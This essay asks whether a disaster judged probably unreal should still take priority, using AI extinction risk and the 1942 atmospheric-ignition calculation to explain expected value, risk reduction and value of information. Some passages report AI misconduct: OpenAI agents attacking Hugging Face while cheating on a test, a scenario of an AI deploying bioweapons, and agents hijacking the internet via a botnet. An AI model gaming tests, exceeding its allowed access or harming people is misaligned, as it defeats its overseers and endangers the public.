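# Whether to prioritise the most important possible risk even if it is probably not real

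## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A person may believe that a disaster will probably never happen, but that it would be worse than any other if it did. Some people conclude that such a risk should come first. Others answer that the size of an imagined loss is little help in setting priorities, and that the decision should depend on how plausible the disaster is and how much it would cost to guard against it. The same disagreement can arise over asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war. In 2026 the most prominent version is about artificial intelligence.

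An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI system cures most diseases and ends poverty, then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities because people are in its way, and sends drones after the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the passage as an example of the scenarios he doubts. Extinction could also happen more slowly. *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article by Broad and Metz from September 2026, mentions AI hoarding the world's economic resources until people go without food, housing or medicine. Humans could also lose control without anyone dying. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of AI companies warned that AI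 capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Many of the harms people fear from AI are smaller than these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but people could presumably recover from it.

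Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and his essay dates from the week the dispute reached the general public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. Both added that current models pose no such threat. Coxon fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Researchers had been quitting over similar fears since 2023, and the blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, did not know why this resignation drew 170 million views. He guessed that it was the timing, since AI had just solved a famous open problem in mathematics and, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's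 agents had attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. On 12 September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, citing the same attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. But Donald Trump refused, and China's Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The argument was still going in November, when Amodei proposed five principles for legislation.

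### The claim and the reply

A careful defender of prioritising a risk that is probably not real argues that when a loss is big enough, even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. The bluntest version of the claim, "this would matter most if true, so it comes first, though I doubt it is true," sounds as if large stakes could replace evidence.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a good recent example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research to work on AI safety and set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted, although he is no expert and did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, because he does not know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, would like as many people as possible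 to think seriously about the risk. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. (He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since the world population is a little over eight billion.) The argument applies even for someone who thinks extinction unlikely, provided they put its probability at 0.1% or more. Strictly speaking, Gowers is unsure, which is easier to defend than "I doubt it". Someone who says "I doubt it" might put the chance anywhere from four in ten to one in a trillion.

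Timing also supports the claim. If the only proof that a catastrophe was possible is the catastrophe itself, then waiting for better evidence is itself a decision with consequences. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), who oppose the claim, accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that by the time anyone has concrete evidence it may be too late.

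Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, an answer to Amodei's essay, gives a sharp version of the reply. It observes that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction. But how bad an outcome would be tells us little about how probable it is, and "probability should be doing the work". The argument can be extended to comparisons between extinction risks. An asteroid, an alien invasion and a rogue AI could each kill everybody, so anyone who wants to rank them has to use something other than the size of the loss.

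Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that policymakers who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the people their policy burdens, especially when the burden is heavy and falls on some more than others. If the two of them predicted an 80% probability of aliens landing within ten years, they write, nobody would take the number seriously without asking for the evidence behind it. Their policy example is a restriction on open AI models, which developers release for others to use freely. They ask whether a government can persuade the firms and users who benefit from these models to make that sacrifice for a speculative future risk. They consider asteroids an exception because an impact is a purely physical event whose probability scientists can estimate from past observations and a reliable model.

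Taken literally, the reply that "only plausibility and cost should decide" means a homeowner should treat a dripping tap and a house fire alike whenever they are equally probable and cost the same to prevent. The view that a risk can be doubtful and still come first is equally silly if taken literally, because any sufficiently lurid story would then take priority. The better version of the reply also considers the size of the loss, and the Homeland Security Newswire author wants analysts to examine both consequence and likelihood, but separately. The reply rules out using the size of a loss to judge how likely it is.

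### The quantities, in one kitchen

Both sides are arguing about a multiplication, and its parts need names.

A family lives in an old house and suspects that the wiring of one kitchen circuit is faulty. A *credence* is how probable a person takes a claim to be, as a number from 0 to 1. The family's credence that the circuit will start a serious fire in the next ten years, if they leave it alone, is 0.01. This is the *baseline risk*, p, which is the probability of the feared event if nobody takes the action under discussion. The *stakes*, L, are how much they would lose in the fire, say £300,000. So they think a fire will almost certainly not happen, but would be the worst thing to befall the household.

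*Expected value* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. If the family does nothing, there is a 0.01 chance of losing £300,000 and a 0.99 chance of losing nothing, so the expected value is −£3,000.

An electrician offers to replace the circuit. The new wiring would remove 0.008 of the 0.01 probability of a fire, but the family thinks there is a 0.001 chance that a botched job would start one. The *risk reduction*, d, is the amount by which an action lowers the probability of the event, after subtracting any chance that it causes the event. Here d is 0.008 − 0.001 = 0.007. The *cost of acting*, C, is everything the family gives up by acting: money, delayed benefits, other work left undone, and new risks other than the feared event. The electrician charges £700. Takeaway meals while the kitchen is out of use add £100, and a 2% chance of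 drilling through a pipe and causing £5,000 of water damage adds another £100, so C is £900.

With the new circuit, the remaining fire risk of 0.003 has an expected cost of £900. The work costs another £900, so the expected value is −£1,800, which is £1,200 better for the family than doing nothing. Calculating d × L − C also gives £1,200, and the usual rule for when to act on an improbable risk is based on this comparison.

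The baseline risk, p, does not appear in that expression, but it limits d, because nobody can reduce a risk by more than its full probability. The reduction can easily be smaller than p, or even negative. If the family has the wrong circuit replaced, p and L stay the same, but d falls to −0.001 because the work only adds the risk of a botched job.

The distinction between p and d is important in the AI debate. When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. He writes that studying the weak models of the day to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two, spent on the far more instructive models of 2026, could greatly reduce the risk. The feared event is the same in both years, and the main change in this argument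 is how much good he expects a delay to do.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good reason to be careful with *p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe. Unless the person also says what she expects people to do about the danger, her p(doom) is not a baseline risk for any particular action, and it does not indicate d. Some critics reject such numbers altogether. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes researchers as assigning probabilities without a framework for doing so.

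Money may be the smaller part of C. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI is slowed down, some people will likewise die before a cure arrives. He also counts the possibility that authoritarian states develop powerful AI first. This fits the definition of a new risk, because it is a bad outcome that the precaution itself could cause and is different from the one it was meant to prevent.

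### Four things "prioritise" can mean

A person who says that a risk "should come first" could mean at least four things: thinking about the risk, investigating it, spending money on it, or giving up something large because of it. These could require anything from an evening's reading to suspending an industry.

Thinking about a possible risk takes little time. Gowers took less than 24 hours to read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction.

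Investigating a risk means doing work that could change one's credence in it. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that it could not. NASA puts the chance that an asteroid will threaten human existence this century at essentially zero, as Broad and Metz report, and still runs an Asteroid Threat Assessment Project on supercomputers. A low credence therefore doesn't rule out investigating, and is sometimes the result of it.

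Spending means committing money or working time to making the event less likely. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks. In his September essay, he goes further and wants companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, which means giving up some of the progress they are competing for, though he rules out a complete halt. Coxon made a large personal sacrifice by resigning after four months from a company where shares vest after six, so he lost all his equity, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. It is less clear how much Tsimerman sacrificed, because he gave up a career in research but also said that he no longer saw much future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

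The example of the family with the suspect circuit shows why it is consistent to accept the first two and refuse the last. Suppose their credence of 0.01 comes from a one-in-ten chance that the circuit has a fault, and a one-in-ten chance that a faulty circuit starts a fire. A reliable inspection costs £80. There is a nine-in-ten chance that it finds nothing, in which case they keep their £900. If it finds the fault, a repair cuts a fire risk of 0.1 by 0.079, which is worth £23,700. Inspecting first therefore leaves them about £2,200 better off in expectation than doing nothing, compared with £1,200 for replacing the circuit blind. Selling the house in a hurry would remove the whole risk, which is worth £3,000, but they would lose £40,000 on the sale. So they book the inspection and stay where they are. The fire is equally probable and equally ruinous in both decisions, so they decide differently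 only because of what each action costs and what it achieves.

Some people in the AI debate hold this combination of views. The Homeland Security Newswire author thinks that Amodei's scenarios "deserve serious investigation" but are nowhere near justified yet. In his essay *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) agrees with all of Amodei's observations and, to a large degree, his concerns, but still strongly opposes what Amodei wrote.

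Under this combination, the family can refuse to sell on their present credence, but they cannot sensibly promise to refuse whatever the inspector finds. The Trinity test went ahead in 1945 after the calculation had come out the right way, and there would have been little point in calculating if the answer could not have stopped the test. Gowers admits that for some time he resisted thinking about AI risk at all, because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He had once put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for much the same reason, after someone told him that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian.

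It also matters who makes the sacrifice. Coxon could give up his own shares without anyone's agreement. He has also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would take something from people who do not share his credence and never agreed to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor demand public justification for measures like the ban. They don't object to a company or a private person acting on a forecast that everyone else finds unconvincing.

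## When an improbable risk is worth acting on

The family with the old wiring was right to pay the electrician because d × L was greater than C. The same comparison works for other risks.

If nobody acts, the feared event has probability p and would destroy L, so the expected loss is p × L. If someone acts, the probability falls to p − d but they also pay C, so the expected loss is (p − d) × L + C. Acting is the better choice when (p − d) × L + C is less than p × L. The term p × L is on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

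d × L > C

Most precautions remove some fraction, f, of a risk. In that case d is f × p, and the precaution is worth its cost whenever p is greater than C / (f × L). This break-even probability is far below one half when the loss is large and the precaution is cheap and effective.

Suppose a household has a one in 10,000 chance of losing someone in a fire over the ten years that a smoke alarm lasts, and an alarm would halve that chance. They value a life at £2 million, and the alarm, its batteries and the nuisance of false alarms come to £40. Then d is 0.00005 and d × L is £100, so they should buy the alarm. They should still buy it if the chance of a death were only one in 20,000, which would make d × L £50. The feared event has to be a death rather than a fire, because an alarm doesn't stop fires from starting. Out of 10,000 such households, 9,999 would have lost nobody even without an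 alarm, but they were still right to buy one.

Suppose a £300,000 house has a one in 2,000 chance of burning down this year and insurance costs £200. The expected payout is £150, so anyone who counts only money should refuse the policy, and insurers have to charge more than the expected payout to stay in business. Sensible people still buy insurance because losing a home hurts far more than 1,500 times as much as losing £200. If it hurts 3,000 times as much, L is equivalent to £600,000 and d × L is £300, which is more than the premium. L and C therefore have to measure what matters to the people deciding, and money is only a rough guide to that.

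The argument that a risk would matter most if it were real concerns L, the size of the loss. The reply that only plausibility and cost should count concerns p and C. Both can easily overlook d, how much a precaution would reduce the risk. If a nearby star were about to explode and sterilise the Earth, L would be total and p would be close to 1, but spending money on prevention would be pointless because nobody could prevent the explosion. Similarly, a horseshoe hung over the door to guard against fire costs only £5 and addresses a plausible danger, but it doesn't prevent fires.

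The physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem in 1939, when he feared a German atomic bomb and tried to stop other scientists from publishing their work on nuclear chain reactions. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France published anyway, in March and April, after which nobody could contain the news. Szilard may have been right about the stakes, but keeping his own colleagues silent could no longer achieve much. He later had more success keeping secret the results on graphite, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, ruled it out, and never discovered their mistake. Szilard feared the same bomb in both cases, but secrecy about graphite was much more useful against it.

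Some critics of work on AI risk do address d. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. Effective altruists judge a cause by its importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the commenter adds that AI risk would fail the last two tests even if superintelligence were coming. Tractability is how much of a problem extra effort would solve, so it is nearly the same as d. Neglectedness also affects d, because the tenth person to work on a problem can usually add more than the ten-thousandth.

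### Acting without believing

A doctor tells a patient that a mole is probably nothing, then cuts it out and sends it to a laboratory. Suppose she thinks there is a 3% chance that it is melanoma. She would need to be far more than 50% confident to tell the patient that he has cancer, but a small chance is enough to justify removing the mole, since that leaves only a small scar. Whether the mole is cancerous and whether to remove it are different questions. In the same way, a person can say "I doubt this is real, and we should guard against it" without contradiction.

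She would be wrong to raise her credence because melanoma is so dangerous. Evidence for a claim is something we would be more likely to observe if the claim were true than if it were false. Melanoma is deadly whether or not this mole is one, so its deadliness is no evidence about the mole. Her 0.03 has to come from things like the mole's colour and edges. Severity sometimes even counts against a claim. Small earthquakes far outnumber great ones, so someone who knows only that an earthquake is coming should expect a small one. Adding further steps to a story to make its disaster worse also makes the story less probable, because more things have to happen.

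A 1939 argument between Szilard and Enrico Fermi shows how easily people confuse what to believe with what to do. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative about the chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. Ord explains that a conservative scientist avoids claiming dramatic results, whereas a conservative planner assumes that things may be more dangerous than the best estimate implies. Both men could have been right, since Fermi was being cautious about what to believe and Szilard about what to do. When they met Edward Teller that March to decide whether to publish, Fermi was outvoted two to one and agreed to abide by the majority, which he could do without changing his mind about the physics. Ord sees the same misunderstanding in discussions of AI, where developers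 "conservatively" assume that progress will not be faster than expected and safety researchers "conservatively" assume that it will.

The September 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire relies on the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a good rule for deciding what to believe. If a claim starts at one in a million, a person needs evidence about a million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false before her credence reaches one half. But it is a bad rule for deciding what to do, because nobody needs extraordinary evidence of a coming fire before buying a smoke alarm. The evidence a decision needs depends on the break-even probability, so a cheap precaution against a great loss needs little evidence and an expensive one may need a lot. The article's claim that "probability should be doing the work" is correct when the question is whether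 AI agents will take over the internet, but what to do about it also depends on the size of the loss and the effect of the precaution.

Nor does a chance of extinction justify almost any cost, as the author fears, because d may be very small. A measure that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion would save 0.008 expected lives among the eight billion people now alive, and few people would close a motorway for that. (The sum is harder if L includes everyone who might live in the future, and some philosophers doubt that the rule holds at all for such tiny probabilities.)

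The author comes close to the rule elsewhere in the article, praising the Manhattan Project's physicists for investigating "until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". By that standard, a minor decision can go ahead on weaker evidence than a major one.

### When the stakes cancel

When two risks threaten the same loss, the size of that loss doesn't help in choosing between them. Suppose a foundation has £1 billion to spend on one of two extinction risks, A and B. The spending would be worth d × L − C in either case. The loss L and the cost C are the same for both risks, so only d, the reduction in risk, can differ, and the foundation should choose whichever risk the money would reduce more.

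Suppose the baseline risk is 5% for A and 0.01% for B. A is 500 times as probable, but the choice between them also depends on what the money would achieve in each case.

| Share of A that £1 billion removes | d for A | Share of B that £1 billion removes | d for B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 | 50% | 0.00005 | A, by ten to one |
| 0.1% | 0.00005 | 50% | 0.00005 | Equal |
| 0.02% | 0.00001 | 50% | 0.00005 | B, by five to one |

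B comes first only if £1 billion would remove a share of B more than 500 times as large as the share it would remove of A. Nobody can remove more than all of a risk, so B cannot come first if the money would remove more than 0.2% of A. Plausibility therefore usually decides such comparisons, because a tiny p leaves very little risk to remove. But a well-understood danger with a known remedy can still deserve the money ahead of a much more probable one that nobody knows how to reduce.

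If the projects also differ in price, the foundation should compare d per pound. Suppose £1 billion would remove 1% of A, as in the top row, but somebody offers to remove a tenth of B for £10 million. Per pound, that offer reduces the probability of extinction twice as much as work on A does. The foundation should take the offer and spend the other £990 million on A.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions. Governments are right not to worry much about them, because an invasion is very improbable and no defence is available. The same argument applies to any extinction risk with a low enough d. It does not show that governments should ignore L when they choose between preventing extinction and building a hospital, because the losses differ and L no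 longer cancels.

### Paying to find out

The family's £80 inspection made sense partly because it could save them from a £900 job they didn't need. An investigation can also be worth paying for when the full response would cost far more than the current odds justify.

Imagine a village below an old dam. Engineers think there is a one in 500 chance that the dam has a hidden crack, and that a cracked dam would have an even chance of failing over the next thirty years, so p is 0.001. A failure would cost £1 billion. A new dam would remove the whole risk for £20 million, but removing a 0.001 chance of losing £1 billion is worth only £1 million, so the village should not rebuild.

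A survey that would find any crack costs £100,000 and will almost certainly find nothing. If it does find a crack, the probability of a failure rises from 0.001 to 0.5, and a new dam is then worth £500 million to the village, or £480 million after subtracting the cost of building it. A one in 500 chance of gaining £480 million is worth £960,000, so the village should commission the survey even though rebuilding the dam costs twenty times what it is worth today.

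Economists call that £960,000 the *value of information*, and it is the most the village should pay for a perfect survey. If the surveyors would miss half of all cracks, the survey is worth only £480,000. If they would also raise a false alarm at one sound dam in a hundred, the village has roughly a 1% chance of spending £20 million for nothing. That takes off another £200,000, leaving £280,000, which is still well above the survey's price.

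The information has value only if it can change what someone does and arrives while there is still time to use it. A village that could never raise £20 million would learn only that it was in danger, though it might decide to move.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the design of nuclear weapons. Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If this energy made the surrounding nitrogen react too, the reaction might spread around the world.

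Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, and discuss the danger to the atmosphere. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton later recalled that they had agreed further experiments were needed to confirm that the atmosphere was safe. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe analysed the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says that his result quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later gave the question to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and Bethe thought Konopinski's calculations were much better than his own.

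Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a classified report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, so it may not match the wartime calculations exactly. They compared how fast reacting nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they used the physical size of the nuclei to get a deliberately high figure, and they assumed a very energetic reaction. The hot air loses energy as its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.

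Wiescher and Langanke explain that the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. The 1946 report calls the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". This ratio falls as the air gets hotter, but it reaches its minimum of about 1.6 only at temperatures that none of the bombs then under consideration could produce. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction with an accelerator built for the purpose and found it even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

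The check required little compared with the village's survey. It took some of a few physicists' time, whereas the full response would have been to give up the bomb during a war in which they feared that Germany was building one. In *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, an online thought experiment, the questioner asks readers what they would have done in April 1945 if the chance of ignition had been 0.01%, 1%, 50% or nearly 100%. Whatever the chance, one reader would first put the argument to other physicists and then to the project's leaders. The reader also suggests measuring how nitrogen nuclei interact.

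The Homeland Security Newswire author presents this episode as a model for the AI debate. It is a good model, but it doesn't support the view that severity is irrelevant to the decision. When Bethe began his calculations, the danger was only a theoretical possibility. It deserved the attention of some of the best physicists alive because the loss would have been total. The physicists were also looking for evidence that the explosion would be safe, whereas the author asks Amodei for evidence that AI is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to slow down.

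#### The three-in-a-million threshold

Many accounts of the episode give a number for how much risk the project would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck published an article about Compton in *The American Weekly* in 1959. According to Nautilus, she reported that he had decided work should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million.

The three-in-a-million threshold is easier to defend than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing them all is an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. Someone who thought the bomb would shorten the war by a few weeks could have accepted that risk.

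But Compton may never have set such a threshold. The story comes from an interview fourteen years after Trinity, and even the number is uncertain, since Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere, and that Compton never saw the calculations. Bethe's memory wasn't perfect either, since he thought the interview had taken place in about 1947. The number is still hard to believe, because an energy budget produces a ratio of losses to gains, and nothing in the 1946 report turns that ratio into a probability. Compton also remembered thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity, which suggests he had no acceptable level of risk in mind. There is good evidence that physicists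 checked the danger, but the threshold is best treated as an anecdote.

The anecdote has nevertheless reached the AI debate. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate what he called the Compton constant, the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes him as saying it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". (The newspaper that reported his appeal also gave the wartime threshold as one in three million.) He hopes a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. Their calculation would be harder than Konopinski's, because he knew which reaction to worry about and how the heat would escape.

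#### How far to trust the answer

By 1945, Bethe had no doubt left that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He told Horgan that at Trinity he worried only about the initiator, which he had helped design, and about the bomb fizzling. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but physicists already knew by then that this was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

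Ord thinks the scientists who calculated the risk of atmospheric ignition had less reason for confidence than they supposed. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. They assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the form they were relying on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. They had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one for atmospheric ignition, and they knew more about the reactions involved.

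After a reassuring calculation, most of the remaining risk may be the chance that the calculation is wrong. If, to use invented numbers, one such argument in a hundred contains a serious error, and one in a thousand of those errors conceals a real catastrophe, then the remaining risk is one in 100,000. That is more than three times Compton's supposed limit, whatever the calculated safety factor. The comparison with Castle Bravo is a little unfair to Konopinski. The Bravo scientists tried to predict the yield accurately, whereas he and Teller chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, so many of their possible mistakes would have been harmless. But exaggerating every known danger does not protect against one that nobody has thought of. The 1946 report ends by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

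Ord would have liked a second team to work on the problem independently, and a "red team" to look for the strongest arguments against going ahead. Wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the physicists doing the checking wanted their country to have the bomb. Another team would have cost little compared with the rest of the Manhattan Project and might have found a mistake the first one had missed.

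The German programme faced a similar question and seems to have left it open. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be absolutely certain of keeping a nuclear chain reaction under control. Speer recalled that he never got a final answer, and that Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. According to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on the bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons.

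## How much it is worth paying to reduce a very large risk

About eight billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability that AI kills everyone would save about 8,000 lives in expectation. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life from malaria. Saving 8,000 people that way would cost $40 million. So someone who wants to save as many living people as possible should prefer work to prevent extinction if it achieves the one-in-a-million reduction for less than $40 million.

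Many people who worry about extinction think this calculation leaves out nearly everything at stake, because it ignores everyone who would have been born later.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to estimate the number of future people in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, more than a million for every person alive now. He infers that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential) by "one-millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least as much as a hundred million lives. He gets this figure by multiplying the reduction in risk (d = 10⁻⁸) by the number of future lives (L = 10¹⁶). If only present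 people count, the same reduction is worth 80 lives.

Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ conservative, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. His estimate for a future full of such minds is 10⁵⁴ years of life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have made estimates for real projects, and they put the expected cost of early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids at only fourteen cents per life saved.

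Some philosophers see nothing good in creating extra happy people, so they would leave most of the 10¹⁶ future people out of the calculation. Thorstad grants that future lives count but objects to the arithmetic.

### Surviving this century is not enough

Suppose every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 0.8, the chance of surviving the first two is 0.64, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive:

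0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

With a risk of 0.1% a century, the answer is 999. Bostrom's scenario has ten million centuries in it.

Suppose somebody removes this century's risk completely but can't change the risk in later centuries. Humanity is certain to survive this century and can expect four more after it, so the total rises from four to five. If the risk is instead 0.1% a century, the total rises from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, and removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century. Thorstad takes this model from Ord and develops it in *High risk, low reward*. One more century of human life is a great deal, but Bostrom's future is ten million times larger.

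Bostrom's tiny reduction looks very different in this model. A century in his scenario contains a billion lives. If every century carries a 20% risk, survivors of this one can expect five centuries including it, so L is five billion lives and a reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million. (It is even less than the 80 lives above because his imagined Earth holds only a billion people at a time.)

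In Thorstad's model, work to prevent extinction is less valuable the more likely extinction is, although people who think extinction is likely usually take that as a reason to do the work. Cutting this century's risk by one thousandth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much if the risk is 0.2% a century as if it is 20%, because at the higher risk the people saved can be expected to have few successors.

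Thorstad tries several assumptions that might restore the astronomical figures. Later centuries might be better than this one, with more people living longer lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from now, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of that distance, it is worth four and a half present centuries. An action might also reduce the risk in every future century, but even a permanent 10% cut to a 20% risk would be worth only five-ninths of the present century.

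*Three mistakes* also objects to calling Bostrom's reduction minute. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk per century would have to be about two in a million. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%, and people would have to keep it there for a billion years.

Risks from other causes also reduce the benefit of dealing with any single danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion on defences against biological catastrophes. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. On their most favourable assumptions, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50 if the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, and to $250 if the defences reduce the risk only in this century. He estimates that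 good global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a civilisation with powerful new technology enters a "time of perils", in which it either destroys itself or learns to live safely. If so, surviving the next century or two could secure a very long future.

Thorstad agrees that this would change the result. The table gives his figures for the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, if the risk is 20% a century until the danger ends. The figures are multiples of the value of the present century.

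| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3 |

Reducing a very large risk is worth a great deal only if the period of danger is short and the world is very safe afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first will be safe after the weekend, so she should spend a lot on surviving it. The second will be in danger for a whole year, so she will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

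Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad asks how this would happen and why it would cut the risk so sharply. He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rich society should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad answers that the dangers come mainly from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay for global safety.

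He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority capable of managing every other risk. This is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to work on AI, because the system that might kill everyone might also make later centuries safe if it went well.

The reply can affect a person's calculation even if she doesn't find it convincing. Suppose she is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and gives 1% credence to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160, or about 1.7 centuries. Almost all of that value comes from a future she thinks is very unlikely. Someone who distrusts improbable disasters with enormous stakes has the same reason to distrust this calculation.

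### What people now alive would pay

None of this matters to a government that counts only its living citizens, but it still needs a way to compare deaths with money. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. It doesn't put a price on any particular person, since nobody knows which of the 100,000 would have died.

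When American agencies write safety rules, they value each life saved at about $10 million. The newsletter Platypus Economics applies this figure to airbags. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, so each life saved costs $1.2 million. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $50 billion a year, so airbags are well worth their cost.

The same method works for extinction. If a programme would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000, to each American. There are about 340 million Americans, so the American government could justify spending up to $3.4 trillion on the programme even if it gave no weight to foreigners or to anyone not yet born.

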